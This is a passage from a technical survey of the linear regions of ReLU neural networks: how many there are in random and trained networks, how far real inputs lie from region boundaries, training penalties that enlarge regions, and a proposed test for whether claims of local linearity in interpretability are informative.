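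With a third hidden layer, the construction can put exactly 2ⁿ regions on each bump, so a formula with k solutions gives a network with 1 + k·2ⁿ regions. The network has one region if the formula has no solutions and at least 2ⁿ + 1 otherwise. Even an estimate guaranteed to be within a factor smaller than 2ⁿ + 1 would therefore be enough to decide whether the formula has a solution.

These are worst-case results about networks built to be difficult. Stargalla and colleagues suggest that networks trained in the ordinary way may have few enough regions to allow faster algorithms, but leave this for later work. The results on approximation and on telling one region from several also apply only to regions defined by the network's output. Telling one activation region from several is trivial, since any first-layer neuron with a nonzero weight creates at least two. One can count activation regions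 by testing each of the 2^N patterns, which is feasible for 20 neurons but not for 96.

The total also depends on which of the six definitions of a region is used. Stargalla and colleagues prove that the number of activation patterns is always the largest of the six counts and the number of different affine functions the smallest. They also found that one published algorithm counts a different kind of region from the one named in its paper.

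Both bounds in the table hold whether one counts linear regions or activation regions. Montúfar and colleagues' lower bound is for linear regions, Serra and colleagues' upper bound is for activation regions, and a network always has at least as many activation regions as linear regions.

### What random weights produce

Two 2019 papers by Hanin and Rolnick shifted attention from the maximum number of regions to the typical number. The first, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proves that for a network with random weights and biases, the average number of regions along a line segment in input space is proportional to the segment's length times N, the number of neurons. The number of layers does not appear in this estimate, so extra layers increase the average only by adding neurons.

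A neuron switches when the weighted sum of its inputs crosses a level set by its bias. To switch many times, the sum has to swing back and forth across that level. If the level is random, small swings are unlikely to cross it, and wide swings require steep slopes. With moderate slopes and random biases, each neuron therefore switches a few times at most along a segment of moderate length, so N neurons produce a number of regions proportional to N.

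The sawtooth has the properties that this argument rules out. Its slope doubles with every layer, and each layer's kink is at the exact height needed to cut every tooth in two. A tooth that doesn't reach the next layer's kink produces no new teeth. When Hanin and Rolnick added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases, the sawtooth had far fewer pieces.

Montúfar and colleagues had argued earlier that any sufficiently small change to the weights of a network with very many regions preserves those regions, because each has nonzero volume. Random weights therefore have some chance of giving at least that many regions, though they added that this chance may be very small. The noise experiment is consistent with both points, since noise of 0.1 is evidently much too large to preserve the sawtooth's regions.

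The second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, extends the result from lines to the whole input space. Take a cube in a space of n input dimensions. If N is at least n, Hanin and Rolnick prove that

(average number of activation regions in the cube) / (volume of the cube) ≤ (TN)ⁿ / n!

where T is a constant that does not depend on N. The theorem has several conditions:

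- The weights have a continuous random distribution, and so do the biases once the weights are fixed.
- The neurons' gradients with respect to the input are not too large on average. The condition covers all powers of their length, so rare but enormous gradients can also violate it.
- The biases do not bunch up too closely around any value.
- No two connections share a weight. This rules out convolutional networks, although Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result for them.
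- The cube is not too small.

T depends on the limits on the gradients and the biases. For wide networks with standard random initialisation, these limits are moderate and depend on depth only through the ratio of depth to width. The theorem does not apply if every bias is exactly zero, but Hanin and Rolnick report that such networks have, if anything, fewer regions.

This is an upper bound, so typical networks could still have far fewer regions. Hanin and Rolnick argue informally that they don't. Standard initialisation keeps the typical size of a neuron's gradient the same in every layer, so a neuron in the fifth layer should make about as many cuts as one in the first. The average number of regions over the whole input space should then be about Nⁿ/n!, as in a network with one hidden layer. For 96 neurons and two inputs this gives 96²/2 = 4,608, close to the exact figure of 4,657 for one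 layer. The folding construction produces about 7,500 times as many regions.

The density of regions also depends on the units of the input. Multiplying all the biases in a network by ten makes the whole arrangement of regions ten times larger in every direction. The total number of regions stays the same, but a segment of fixed length crosses fewer of them. A figure such as "50 regions per unit length" therefore means little without the length of a typical change to the data in the same units.

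### Counts in trained networks

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the gradients stay moderate during training, so whether the counts stay low is an empirical question. The first detailed measurements are seven years old and come from small, fully connected networks.

Hanin and Rolnick trained several such networks on MNIST to a test accuracy of 95 to 98%. In each of six training runs, they counted the regions along 100 lines, each passing through the all-zero image and a random training image. At the start of training, there was about one region per neuron along each whole line. The number fell slightly early in training, then rose again, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value over 20 epochs (passes through the training data).

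Counts in planes behaved the same way. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions in planes through the all-zero image and two training images. Before training, they found about N²/2 regions, where N is the number of neurons. That would be 1,800 regions for three layers of 20 neurons. The count changed little over 20 epochs of training.

Recognising digits is an easy task and may not require many regions. To test this, Hanin and Rolnick gave some of the images random labels, which a network can only memorise. The three-layer, 96-neuron network then had slightly more regions along each line, and the number grew with the share of random labels, but never by more than a small factor. They also trained the same architecture to memorise random labels for random points in the plane. The network started with about 4,600 regions, and the count rose as it memorised more points, except at the largest number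 of points, where training essentially failed.

In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) confirm the result for lines and cover more of the range where training fails. They prove that a line crosses at most (w₁ + 1)(w₂ + 1)…(w_L + 1) regions of a ReLU network with layer widths w₁, …, w_L, however many inputs the network has. For three layers of 32 neurons, this limit is 33³ = 35,937. Their exact counts for random and trained networks with 160 to 384 neurons were all far below the limit.

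They then tested how much of this capacity training can use. They built target functions of one input with a known number of straight pieces, and trained three-layer networks of increasing width to match each target to within 0.02 everywhere. By the formula, a function with eight pieces needs at least three neurons. The smallest network that matched one in at least two of three runs had 150 neurons. No network they tried, up to 192 neurons, could match 24 or 32 pieces. The results are rather noisy (12 pieces needed only 138 neurons), but the gap between the formula and the trained networks is very large. Training seems to have trouble putting the kinks in the right places. A shortage of pieces probably explains little of the gap, because a random network with 150 neurons has about 150 pieces along a whole line.

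Qi and colleagues based the finding in the paper's title on the 96-neuron architecture with two inputs. They trained it on random points with random labels, and added points to make the task harder. The counts below are averages over five runs. They start at about 1,150 rather than 4,600 because they cover only the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1.

| Training points | Before training | 1,000 epochs | 10,000 epochs | 50,000 epochs |
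|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,784 | 1,950 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 2,730 | 3,929 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 2,233 | 2,774 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,360 | 1,502 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 97 | 452 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 44 | 68 | 41 |

Qi and colleagues call this "expressivity saturation" and summarise it as networks using fewer regions when tasks get harder, which is true of only part of the table. The final count nearly doubles as the task gets harder from 200 to 500 points. It then declines, and at 5,000 points it drops below its starting value. With 10,000 points the network ends up with 41 regions, about as many as eight or nine neurons in a single layer could make.

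The amount of training can't explain the difference in counts between the smaller and larger datasets, although larger datasets mean more weight updates per epoch. With the paper's usual batches of 32 points, 50,000 epochs on 200 points come to about 350,000 updates, and the count at that stage is 2,436. For 10,000 points, 1,000 epochs come to about 313,000 updates, and the count is 44.

Failed training better explains the low region count. With 10,000 random points, the network learned very little and did not form a useful boundary between the two classes. The table therefore fits the 2019 results quite well, since memorising more points takes more regions until the network can no longer fit them.

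However, Hanin and Rolnick also trained this architecture on 5,000 random points and reported no such collapse, so details of the training probably matter. Qi and colleagues' own results provide some evidence of this. With 5,000 points, a different random initialisation gave 579 regions after 10,000 epochs, and replacing the Adam optimiser with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) gave 962. They place both in the collapsed range, but 962 is only 16% below the starting value.

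With three inputs, the decline was milder, but training was also much shorter. After 100 epochs, the same network with three layers of 32 had gone from 12,657 regions to 12,209 with 10,000 points and to 6,163 with 100,000. Smaller networks with three layers of 16 gained regions with up to 50,000 points and lost them with 70,000 or more.

Local linearity does not show that a network has learned its task. A collapsed network with 41 regions in the whole square is exactly affine over long distances, and a study that took large regions as a sign of well-organised concepts would rank it above the networks that had learned their task.

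### When there are more inputs than neurons

The title of Hanin and Rolnick's second paper describes typical counts as surprisingly few, which is fair for two or three inputs. But when N is no larger than n, the theorem's bound is 2^N, the same as the number of possible on/off patterns.

This case covers many of the networks in the experiments above. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a network with three layers of 32 or 64 neurons has far more inputs than neurons. Hanin and Rolnick's low counts for MNIST cover only the regions that lines and planes pass through, and their theorem puts no useful limit on the total. A network with random weights and a single hidden layer of 96 neurons has all 2⁹⁶ possible regions. The MNIST training set has only 60,000 images, so almost all of these regions contain no training image.

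Depth can even reduce the maximum number of regions. Serra and colleagues prove that when n is at least N, this maximum is smaller for several layers of equal width than for one layer with the same total number of neurons. In the three-neuron example, a single layer can make eight regions if there are three or more inputs, but a layer of two neurons followed by a layer of one can make at most seven.

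The total is still large when a network has more neurons than inputs. For 10,000 neurons and 784 inputs, Nⁿ/n! is about 10¹²⁰⁵. This is a tiny fraction of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹⁰), but still far too many regions to list.

A network with a huge number of regions can still have large ones. Suppose that each of 96 neurons compares a different pixel with a threshold. The network has 2⁹⁶ regions, but a straight line crosses each threshold at most once, so it passes through at most 97 of them. If the thresholds are far from the data, an image can change a great deal without leaving its region. Conversely, a network with one neuron has only two regions, but an input can still be right next to the boundary between them.

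The relevant count for a claim about changing an input in some way is the number of regions along the path of that change. The line methods described earlier can compute this number exactly, even for a network whose total number of regions can't be computed. At random initialisation, the whole line should pass through about one region per neuron, though most of these regions may lie well outside the range of real data. How many fall within a realistic change depends on how far real inputs are from the region boundaries.

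## Measuring how far region boundaries lie from real inputs

Even an exact count of the regions along a line through a real image doesn't show how close the boundaries are to that image, so the distance has to be measured from the image itself. Hanin and Rolnick found about one region per neuron before training on lines that ran through the all-zero image and an MNIST training image. If x is the training image, each point on such a line is t·x, with the all-zero image at t = 0 and the digit at t = 1. A first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b switches where t(w·x) + b = 0, which gives t = −b / (w·x). Hanin and Rolnick drew the biases with a standard deviation of 0.001. If pixels run from 0 to 1, w·x for a typical digit is several hundred times larger than that, so about 99% of the first layer's switches fall between t = −0.1 and t = 0.1. Nearly all of these boundaries are therefore close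 to the all-zero image and far from the digit along this line.

### The nearest boundary in ordinary networks

For networks with random weights, Hanin and Rolnick prove that the average distance from a random point in a cube to the nearest boundary is at least C/N, where N is the number of neurons and C does not depend on N. The points within a small distance ε of a boundary form a layer 2ε thick, whose volume is about 2ε times the boundary's area. The average boundary area per unit of volume is at most proportional to N. If ε is a small enough multiple of 1/N, the layer therefore fills less than half the cube, and the remaining points are more than ε from any boundary. C gets smaller as the gradients grow or the biases bunch together, so the guarantee is weak for biases as small as 0.001.

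The measured distance to the nearest boundary follows 1/N quite closely, where N is the number of neurons. Hanin and Rolnick measured it from 10,000 random points in MNIST networks of several sizes and averaged over 12 runs. They drew the points from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance for each pixel as the training images. Throughout training, the average distance stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N. For three layers of 64 neurons, N is 192, so the average distance is roughly between 0.002 and 0.008. Real training and test images gave similar results.

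These numbers mean little without the scale of the pixels, which Hanin and Rolnick's description of the experiment omits, but a rough calculation helps recover it. With standard random weights, a first-layer neuron's weight vector has length about √2, and its pre-activation has standard deviation about √2·s, where s is the root-mean-square pixel value of the image. The distance to that neuron's boundary is therefore roughly the absolute value of a normal random variable with standard deviation s. Later layers have about the same ratio of pre-activation to gradient. The smallest of N such distances averages about 1.25·s/N.

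| Pixel scale | Typical s for MNIST | Predicted distance before training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 85 | 107/N |
| 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.42/N |
| Shifted and rescaled to mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 1 | 1.25/N |

The measurements rule out the scale from 0 to 255. The other two scales fit the measured range, but 0 to 1 seems more likely. Distances grew at the start of training, and in the one network for which Hanin and Rolnick show the full distribution, they were slightly larger after 20 epochs than before training. This growth would be surprising if the distances had started near the top of the range.

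On a scale from 0 to 1, one grey level is about 0.004. A step of length 0.008, spread evenly over 784 pixels, changes each pixel by less than a tenth of a grey level. Nobody could see that change, but a step of the same length toward the nearest boundary is enough to leave the region.

The average distance first rises quickly during training and then falls more slowly. Hanin and Rolnick speculate that regions grow while a network learns general patterns and shrink while it memorises individual examples. Later data support only the second half. Qi and Wei (2023), in *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions*, trained the 96-neuron network from the previous section on random points in a square with random labels. After ten epochs, the number of regions had dropped from about 1,150 to between 791 and 992 for all six dataset sizes, so the average region had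 grown. Random labels contain no general pattern, so early growth can't be a sign that a network has found one. With datasets of up to 1,000 points, the count later rose, which fits memorisation.

### Why some inputs are much closer than others

Distances to the nearest boundary also vary widely around the average. In a network with four layers of 16 neurons, Hanin and Rolnick found distances that differed by many orders of magnitude. They take this as a sign that there are many small regions, but the same spread would arise even if all regions were large, because some inputs would happen to lie next to an edge.

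Lee and colleagues, who devised the frozen-network method for computing gradients, trained a four-layer network on MNIST to 98% accuracy and computed the exact distance from each of the 10,000 test images to the nearest region boundary. The median distance was 0.0006 and the largest was 0.0091. A quarter of the images were within 0.0003 of a boundary, and a quarter were more than 0.0013 away.

If many neurons have boundaries at random distances from an input, the distance to the nearest boundary should follow an exponential distribution. In that distribution, the lower quartile is 0.42 times the median, the upper quartile is twice the median, and the largest of 10,000 values is typically about 14 times the median. The ratios in this network are 0.5, 2.2 and 15, which are close to these values given that the published figures are rounded.

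Under an exponential distribution, about 7% of inputs should be closer to a boundary than a tenth of the median distance. For these inputs, a study that reports only the median will overstate how far exact linearity extends by more than tenfold.

Lee and colleagues found that all 10,000 test images were in different linear regions. They counted the different activation patterns among the images, which gives an upper bound on the number of regions containing them, and the different Jacobians, which gives a lower bound. Both counts were 10,000, so they could determine the exact number without listing any regions.

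### How far the region extends in other directions

The distance to the nearest boundary is a worst case. The earlier estimate for 784 dimensions implies that a single neuron's boundary is typically about 28 times further away in a random direction than in the most direct one, so a boundary 0.005 away by the shortest route is about 0.14 away in a random direction. Half of all directions lead away from the boundary and never reach it.

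With many neurons, the first boundary reached in a random direction usually belongs to a different neuron than the nearest boundary does. The rough calculation above for networks with random weights predicts an average distance of π‖x‖/N to this first boundary, where ‖x‖ is the length of the image vector. MNIST images have a length of about 9.4 when pixels run from 0 to 1, so for 192 neurons the first boundary should be about 0.15 away, compared with 0.0022 for the nearest. The ratio is about 70 rather than 28, mainly because half of the boundaries are behind the starting point.

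Even 0.15 is less than 2% of the image's length. But a random direction is mostly noise, and meaningful changes may behave differently. Brightening an image, for example, multiplies every pixel by the same factor. In a network without biases, this multiplies every pre-activation by that factor and changes none of their signs, so the image stays in its region. Hanin and Rolnick's networks are very close to this case at initialization. An image in such a network could become ten times brighter without crossing a boundary, even if a boundary lies only 0.002 away in another direction. Training changes the biases, so this may not hold after training.

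### Whether regions are larger near data

Published results disagree on whether the regions around real inputs are larger than those elsewhere, and much depends on where "elsewhere" is.

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, followed a path through input space that approaches three training points and moves away from them again. They recorded the size of the Jacobian and how often the path crossed a region boundary. Both were lower near the training points, which suggests that training leaves more space between the data and region boundaries.

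Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, reached the opposite conclusion with a different method. They place a ball of radius r around an input and calculate, layer by layer, the most each pre-activation could change within the ball. A neuron might switch on or off only if this amount is at least the magnitude of its current pre-activation. If C neurons might switch, the ball contains at most 2^C regions, so it lies within a single region when C is zero.

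They applied this to small networks that distinguish the digits 0 and 4 in images of 6 × 6 pixels, with a radius of 0.4. The comparison covered 1,000 points of each of four kinds:

- training images
- test images
- random images with each pixel between its lowest and highest value in the training images
- random images with pixels from the full range of greys

Balls around training images tended to contain more regions than balls around arbitrary points. These counts are upper bounds, so part of the difference could come from looser bounds near the training images. Over 20 epochs, the bounds fell and then rose for all four kinds of point, while the average distance to the nearest boundary rose and then fell. This matches Hanin and Rolnick's two phases, and the trend was clearer for real images than for random ones.

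Brightness may explain part of the disagreement. When biases are small, an input's distance from the nearest boundary is proportional to its root-mean-square pixel value. On a scale from 0 to 1, this value is about 0.58 for an image of random greys and 0.33 for an MNIST digit, so random greys would be further from the boundaries even before training. Hanin and Rolnick used random points with the same pixel means and variances as the digits, and found no clear difference from real images. Comparisons that don't match brightness are hard to interpret, because a difference in distance could come from brightness rather than from anything the network has learned about digits.

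Another approach measures distance only along realistic changes to the input. Real images fill very little of the space of possible pixel values, and researchers often assume that these images lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (Tiwari and Konidaris, 2023) extends Hanin and Rolnick's theorem to such surfaces. The paper measures distance along the manifold, so every point on the way to the boundary is a valid input. This distance can't be shorter than the straight-line distance. The paper's lower bound is again proportional to 1/N, but its constant depends on the shape and curvature of the manifold.

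In the first test, networks with 26 neurons learned to compute a wave along one of two curves, a circle or a pointed curve called a tractrix. The number of regions along each curve stayed near 26 throughout training, but the tractrix had more regions than the circle and its points were closer to the boundaries. Placing the circle in spaces with more and more dimensions did not much change the number of regions along it or the average distance to a boundary, so extra input dimensions alone don't bring boundaries closer along a fixed path.

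Their more realistic test used faces from paintings. They connected pairs of faces made by an image generator with two paths, one through 100 intermediate images from the generator, each a plausible face, and one along a straight line in pixel space, where the intermediate images show the two faces overlaid. Regions were significantly less dense along the path of plausible faces.

This is some of the better evidence that realistic changes cross fewer boundaries, but Tiwari and Konidaris trained the network on random labels, so the result doesn't show that learning a real concept moves boundaries away from the data. Contrast may also be a confounder, because a blend of two pictures usually has less contrast than either, which might bring it closer to the boundaries.

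All of these networks may also have trained too briefly to show what happens in the long run. *GrokAlign* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) describes region migration, which earlier work led by Humayun had observed. During long training, the linear regions move away from the data points and gather around the decision boundary, where the classifier changes its answer. The earlier work used this to explain why some networks become robust to small changes in the input long after they have fitted the training data.

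Delayed improvement of this kind is called grokking. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026), networks trained on MNIST took an average of 2,070 epochs to grok with one common loss function and 7,630 with another. Hanin and Rolnick stopped at 20 epochs, while distances were falling. If region migration is common, distances could rise again much later, and measurements from an early checkpoint would not apply to the final network.

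### Training for larger regions

Networks can have much larger regions than ordinary training gives them. The obvious method is to reward the distance to the boundary, |z| / ‖∇z‖, during training. Lee and colleagues found this awkward, because the reward depends only on the nearest neuron and the division makes it hard to optimise. They instead add a penalty for every neuron:

‖∇z‖² + C·max(0, 1 − |z|).

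The first term keeps gradients small, and the second pushes pre-activations at least 1 away from zero. Both changes increase the distance from inputs to region boundaries. C sets the balance between the two terms.

The table gives the results for the four-layer MNIST network. Lee and colleagues chose the versions with the largest median distance on validation images, allowing either no loss of validation accuracy or a loss of one percentage point.

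| Training | Test accuracy | Lower quartile | Median distance | Upper quartile | Largest distance | Linear regions containing a test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0013 | 0.0091 | 10,000 |
| With penalty, C = 0.25 | 98% | 0.0037 | 0.0092 | 0.0182 | 0.1070 | 9,986 |
| With penalty, C = 1 | 97% | 0.0125 | 0.0297 | 0.0604 | 0.4345 | 8,523 |

The median distance grew by a factor of about 15 with no visible loss of accuracy, and by about 50 with a loss of one percentage point. Lee and colleagues quote factors of 10 and 30, which fits their other measure of distance, the sum of the absolute pixel changes. The distances still closely follow an exponential distribution, with some images very close to a boundary, so the penalty seems to stretch all the distances by a similar factor.

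Even after a fiftyfold increase, the regions are small compared with the images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of 0.03 spread evenly over the image changes each pixel by about a quarter of a grey level. Most test images still lie in a region that contains no other test image.

Images that share a region don't always belong to the same class. In the 98% network with the penalty, all images in the same region had the same label, but in the 97% network, some regions contained similar-looking digits with different labels, such as 1 and 7. A single affine map can separate these digits, so the network may still classify them correctly, but they show that images in the same region don't necessarily share a concept.

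A region can also be large because the network's output barely changes there. In a toy problem with two inputs, the penalty produced a central region where the gradient was zero, so the function was linear there only because it was constant.

The method also worked on a recurrent network (which processes a sequence one step at a time) trained to identify speakers from recordings of Japanese vowels. The median distance rose from 0.00006 to 0.0002 at the same 98% accuracy, and to 0.0012 at 97%. Lee and colleagues tuned this experiment on the test set, so its results are probably somewhat optimistic.

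The gains were much smaller for an 18-layer network on colour photographs of 256 kinds of object. Lee and colleagues measured how much the gradient for the correct class changed between an image and random points near it, rather than the exact distance to a region boundary. The penalty reduced the median change by about 6%, from 777 to 732, and accuracy stayed at about 81%. This measure can't be converted into a radius, but the small reduction does not suggest that regions became ten times larger.

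Computation is one obstacle to scaling. On MNIST, a training step with the full penalty took about 20 times as long as an ordinary step. Estimating the gradients from three random pixels brought this down to a little over twice as long, with similar accuracy and distances to region boundaries.

### Moving region boundaries beyond the decision boundary

Croce and colleagues wanted larger regions so that they could calculate the exact distance to the decision boundary for more inputs. Their penalty applies to a training point if the nearest boundary of its region is closer than one chosen distance, or if the decision boundary is closer than another. The penalty acts on several of the nearest boundaries at first and on fewer as training goes on.

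They report the share of test points that are closer to the decision boundary than to the boundary of their linear region. For each of these points, a single affine map describes the classifier all the way to the decision boundary.

| Dataset and network | Test error, ordinary | Test error, with penalty | Share, ordinary | Share, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, one hidden layer | 12.27% | 11.15% | 1.12% | 99.97% |
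| Traffic signs, ten hidden layers | 11.28% | 12.82% | 0.14% | 94.86% |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 6.73% | 7.40% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Clothing images, one hidden layer | 9.61% | 10.22% | 0.37% | 11.22% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.59% | 1.51% | 0.02% | 0.20% |

In ordinary networks, the linear region around an input almost always ends before the network's answer changes. The penalty reverses this for fully connected networks on traffic signs, but elsewhere it has little effect on the share of inputs whose region ends first.

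In the traffic-sign network with one hidden layer, the smallest change that alters the answer has an average length of about 0.69, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The region boundary is further away than that for nearly every test image, so the average distance to it must be at least about 0.69. This is far larger than any typical distance on MNIST above, although the datasets and networks differ.

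The share compares two distances, so a low value does not mean that the regions are small. On MNIST, the smallest input change that alters the network's answer averages between 0.69 and 1.69, and a region could be much larger without extending that far.

Other evidence from Croce and colleagues suggests that the penalty does create more room between inputs and region boundaries in a convolutional network. They used an exact solver to check whether any change of up to 0.1 in each pixel could make the network misclassify an MNIST image. The solver slows down when many neurons could switch on or off within that range. For an ordinary network, it ran for almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 images and could certify only about 1% of them. With the penalty, it took between 35 and 79 minutes and reached an answer for at least 99.3%. Most neurons in the penalized network therefore probably keep the same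 sign across the range, even if a few still switch.

The effect on accuracy varies widely. To isolate the effect of the region term, Croce and colleagues trained other networks with a penalty on the decision boundary alone. On MNIST, adding the region term raised the error of a network with one hidden layer from 0.93% to 1.51%. On traffic signs, it reduced the error from 12.09% to 11.15%. Stronger penalties can raise the error much more. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the error of a convolutional network trained for robustness to small Euclidean changes rose from 23.3% to 40.9%.

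### Local maps that align with the data

Some recent training methods change the affine map inside a region instead of moving the region's boundaries. Walker and colleagues (2025, 2026) study networks whose Jacobian at a training point x has the form c·xᵀ, where c is a list with one number per class. Every row of the Jacobian is then a multiple of the input. Until the input leaves its region, the output responds only to the part of a change that lies along x, which for an image means making it brighter or dimmer.

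To encourage this, Walker and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the Jacobian at the training points. In the 2026 experiments, the penalty reduced the average time to reach the grokked state on MNIST from 2,070 epochs to 329 with the first loss function, and from 7,630 to 1,170 with the second.

Alignment does not require large regions, so it does not establish that a network has them. The penalty acts on the network's output, whereas the distance to the boundary depends on the hidden neurons, so the output could have a small gradient even at an input close to where some hidden neuron switches. Lee and colleagues' penalty, by contrast, acts directly on every hidden neuron.

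Walker and colleagues prove that an aligned map gives the greatest possible robustness at a training point, subject to a condition that excludes constant functions. They define local robustness as how far x can move before its affine map, extended to the whole input space, gives a different answer. The real network follows that map only inside the region containing x. If x leaves the region before the extended map's answer changes, the result doesn't cover the network's behavior beyond the region.

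Checking alignment takes less computation than measuring region size, because a simplified version needs only the sum of the Jacobian's rows. Walker and colleagues call this sum the region's centroid, but the name is misleading about distances because the centroid usually lies outside the region. The alignment score compares only the centroid's direction with the input's, so two networks could have the same score at an image and very different distances to the nearest boundary.

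## Deciding whether a local linearity claim says anything

In an ordinary MNIST network, exact linearity usually ends before the image has changed visibly. A paper could still truthfully claim that the network encodes digits "locally linearly". A four-step argument suggests that the claim would be trivial:

1. Inside an activation region, every linear readout is affine in the input, for any concept and even for random weights. This fact therefore cannot distinguish a network that encodes a concept from one that does not.
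2. If a region contains only one data point, it contains no pair of examples on which to check a direction.
3. If a region contains at most d + 1 data points in d dimensions, an affine rule can usually fit any labels, so a good fit is no evidence.
4. Each region may have its own direction, but the linear representation hypothesis (LRH) claims the same direction for all inputs.

### Every concept gets the same guarantee

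Sudjianto and colleagues prove a formula for a region's affine map that uses neither the training data nor the labels. Within a region, a random probe on an untrained network is therefore exactly affine, as is a trained "cat" probe on a good image classifier.

A stricter definition of linearity doesn't make a local claim more informative. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on how to formulate the LRH, and gives one version in which the representation of two features together is the sum of their separate representations, and scaling a feature scales its representation. Small changes to the input that stay inside a region satisfy both conditions automatically. If J is the Jacobian, a change u shifts the activations by Ju and a change v shifts them by Jv. Making both changes shifts them by Ju + Jv, and making half of u shifts them by half of Ju.

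*SpecXAI* (2023) calls networks of this kind "effectively" interpretable for a specific input, because the network is linear around that input and linear models are interpretable. This is a fair description of how the output depends on the input's pixels, but a network with random weights is interpretable in the same sense.

The first step rules out only the claim that a region's map is affine, which is uninformative by itself. Claims about which affine map the region has can still be informative, because the coefficients differ from one network to another. For example, it could be informative to learn that a local map for "cat" gives most of its weight to the ears.

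### Regions with one data point

Sudjianto and colleagues trained small networks on several datasets and counted how many training points shared an activation region. The first dataset below consists of points in two noisy concentric rings, and the network classifies each point by ring. The last dataset consists of credit records.

| Dataset | Inputs | Training points | Regions containing a training point | Share of these with one point or one class |
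|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rings | 2 | 1,600 | 530 | 84.9% |
| Boston house prices | 13 | about 400 | 155 | 52.9% |
| Credit records | 35 | about 7,900 | 7,423 | 98.2% |

In the credit network, fewer than 480 regions can contain more than one training point, so at least 93% contain exactly one. When two records share a region, they usually belong to the same class, and a same-class pair can't be used to find a direction that separates the classes. In the ordinary MNIST network described earlier, no two of the 10,000 test images shared a region.

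These counts depend on the size of the dataset as well as on the network. With a million credit records, many of the same regions would contain several records. One could also create a second point by changing the first slightly, but testing a concept requires two points that differ in that concept, and a change that large may move the point out of the region. Judging a local linearity claim therefore requires both the number of points per region and a measurement of how far the region extends.

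### Regions with too few points

An affine rule in d dimensions has d + 1 free parameters, which are d weights and a constant. Each data point contributes one equation. If there are d + 1 points in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), an affine rule can fit any labels exactly, including random ones.

Yes-or-no labels are even easier to fit, because the rule only has to get the sign right. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many labellings are possible. For N points in general position, an affine rule can produce

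2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)]

of the 2^N labellings. Up to N = d + 1, this is all of them. At N = 2(d + 1) it is exactly half, and in high dimensions the share falls quickly after that.

The Boston data have 13 inputs, so the threshold is 14 points. Only two of the 155 regions contain more than that, one with 17 points and one with 20. Even with 20 points, by the formula, an affine rule can separate about 97% of all yes-or-no labellings. Finding an affine rule that perfectly separates a concept inside one of these regions would therefore be no evidence that the network had learned the concept.

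This guarantee applies to a rule that a researcher fits afterwards, and the network's own local map may do much worse. In the region with exactly 14 points, the network's map leaves about 64% of the variance in prices unexplained. An affine rule fitted to the same 14 points would have no error if they were in general position.

In real data, the points in a region may vary in fewer than 13 dimensions. Neighbourhoods in the same town share a property tax rate, for example. If the points vary in only k dimensions, the threshold falls to k + 1. The same applies to a probe on a hidden layer. If the layer has 64 neurons and half of them are off throughout the region, the activations vary in at most 32 dimensions, so the threshold is at most 33 points.

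The threshold also matters beyond linear regions. A probe on a layer with 4,096 neurons can fit random labels for 3,000 sentences if their activations are in general position. Yao and colleagues describe a related problem when comparing two networks. If both layers have at least as many neurons as there are sampled inputs, a similarity measure that ignores all invertible linear changes generally can't distinguish the layers.

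The usual remedy is to test the rule on held-out examples, but when each region contains only one or two data points, fitting the rule uses all of them.

### A different direction in each region

The largest region of the two-rings network has 62 training points in two dimensions, far above the threshold of 3. Sudjianto and colleagues scored local maps by AUC, the chance that a map ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The maps of the five largest regions scored between 0.74 and 0.92 on the points in their own regions, but all five scored about 0.50 on the whole training set.

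Each local direction in this network works only in its own region. No single direction in the plane could separate the rings, because the boundary between them is a circle, which the local maps approximate with short straight pieces.

The three-neuron network from the worked example has the same property on a smaller scale. Where its output y isn't constant, y changes fastest along (2, 0), (1, −1) or (1, 1), depending on the region. The last two are perpendicular. So y is locally linear in the input in all three regions, but it doesn't have a single direction in the input.

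These are directions in input space. A linear probe uses the same weight vector, w, for every activation vector in the layer it reads, but the input direction to which it responds most strongly, Jᵀw, changes from region to region. The fourth step therefore shows only that local linearity in the input doesn't imply a shared direction in the probe's layer. It doesn't refute the LRH for that layer.

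### A test for local claims

The argument suggests a procedure for deciding whether a local claim has content:

1. State the map and the layer, for example "from the pixels to a probe on the third layer" or "from the third layer's activations to the output".
2. Measure the size of the concept change, δ. For a readout, this is the distance between paired inputs that differ in the concept and as little else as possible. For steering, it is the length of the vector added.
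3. Measure ℓ, the distance from the starting input to the region boundary in the direction of the change, and compute ρ = ℓ / δ.
4. Count the data points in each region and check how many regions contain examples both with and without the concept.
5. Repeat the measurements with random weights and with shuffled labels.

If ρ is at least 1, the whole change fits inside the region, because the region is convex. If ρ is 0.1, the guarantee covers the first tenth of the change. ExactLine, an algorithm by Sotoudeh and Thakur, splits a line segment into the pieces on which a network is affine. ℓ is the length of the first piece when the algorithm is run on the segment from one paired input to the other. ExactLine also handles convolutional layers, max pooling and batch normalisation.

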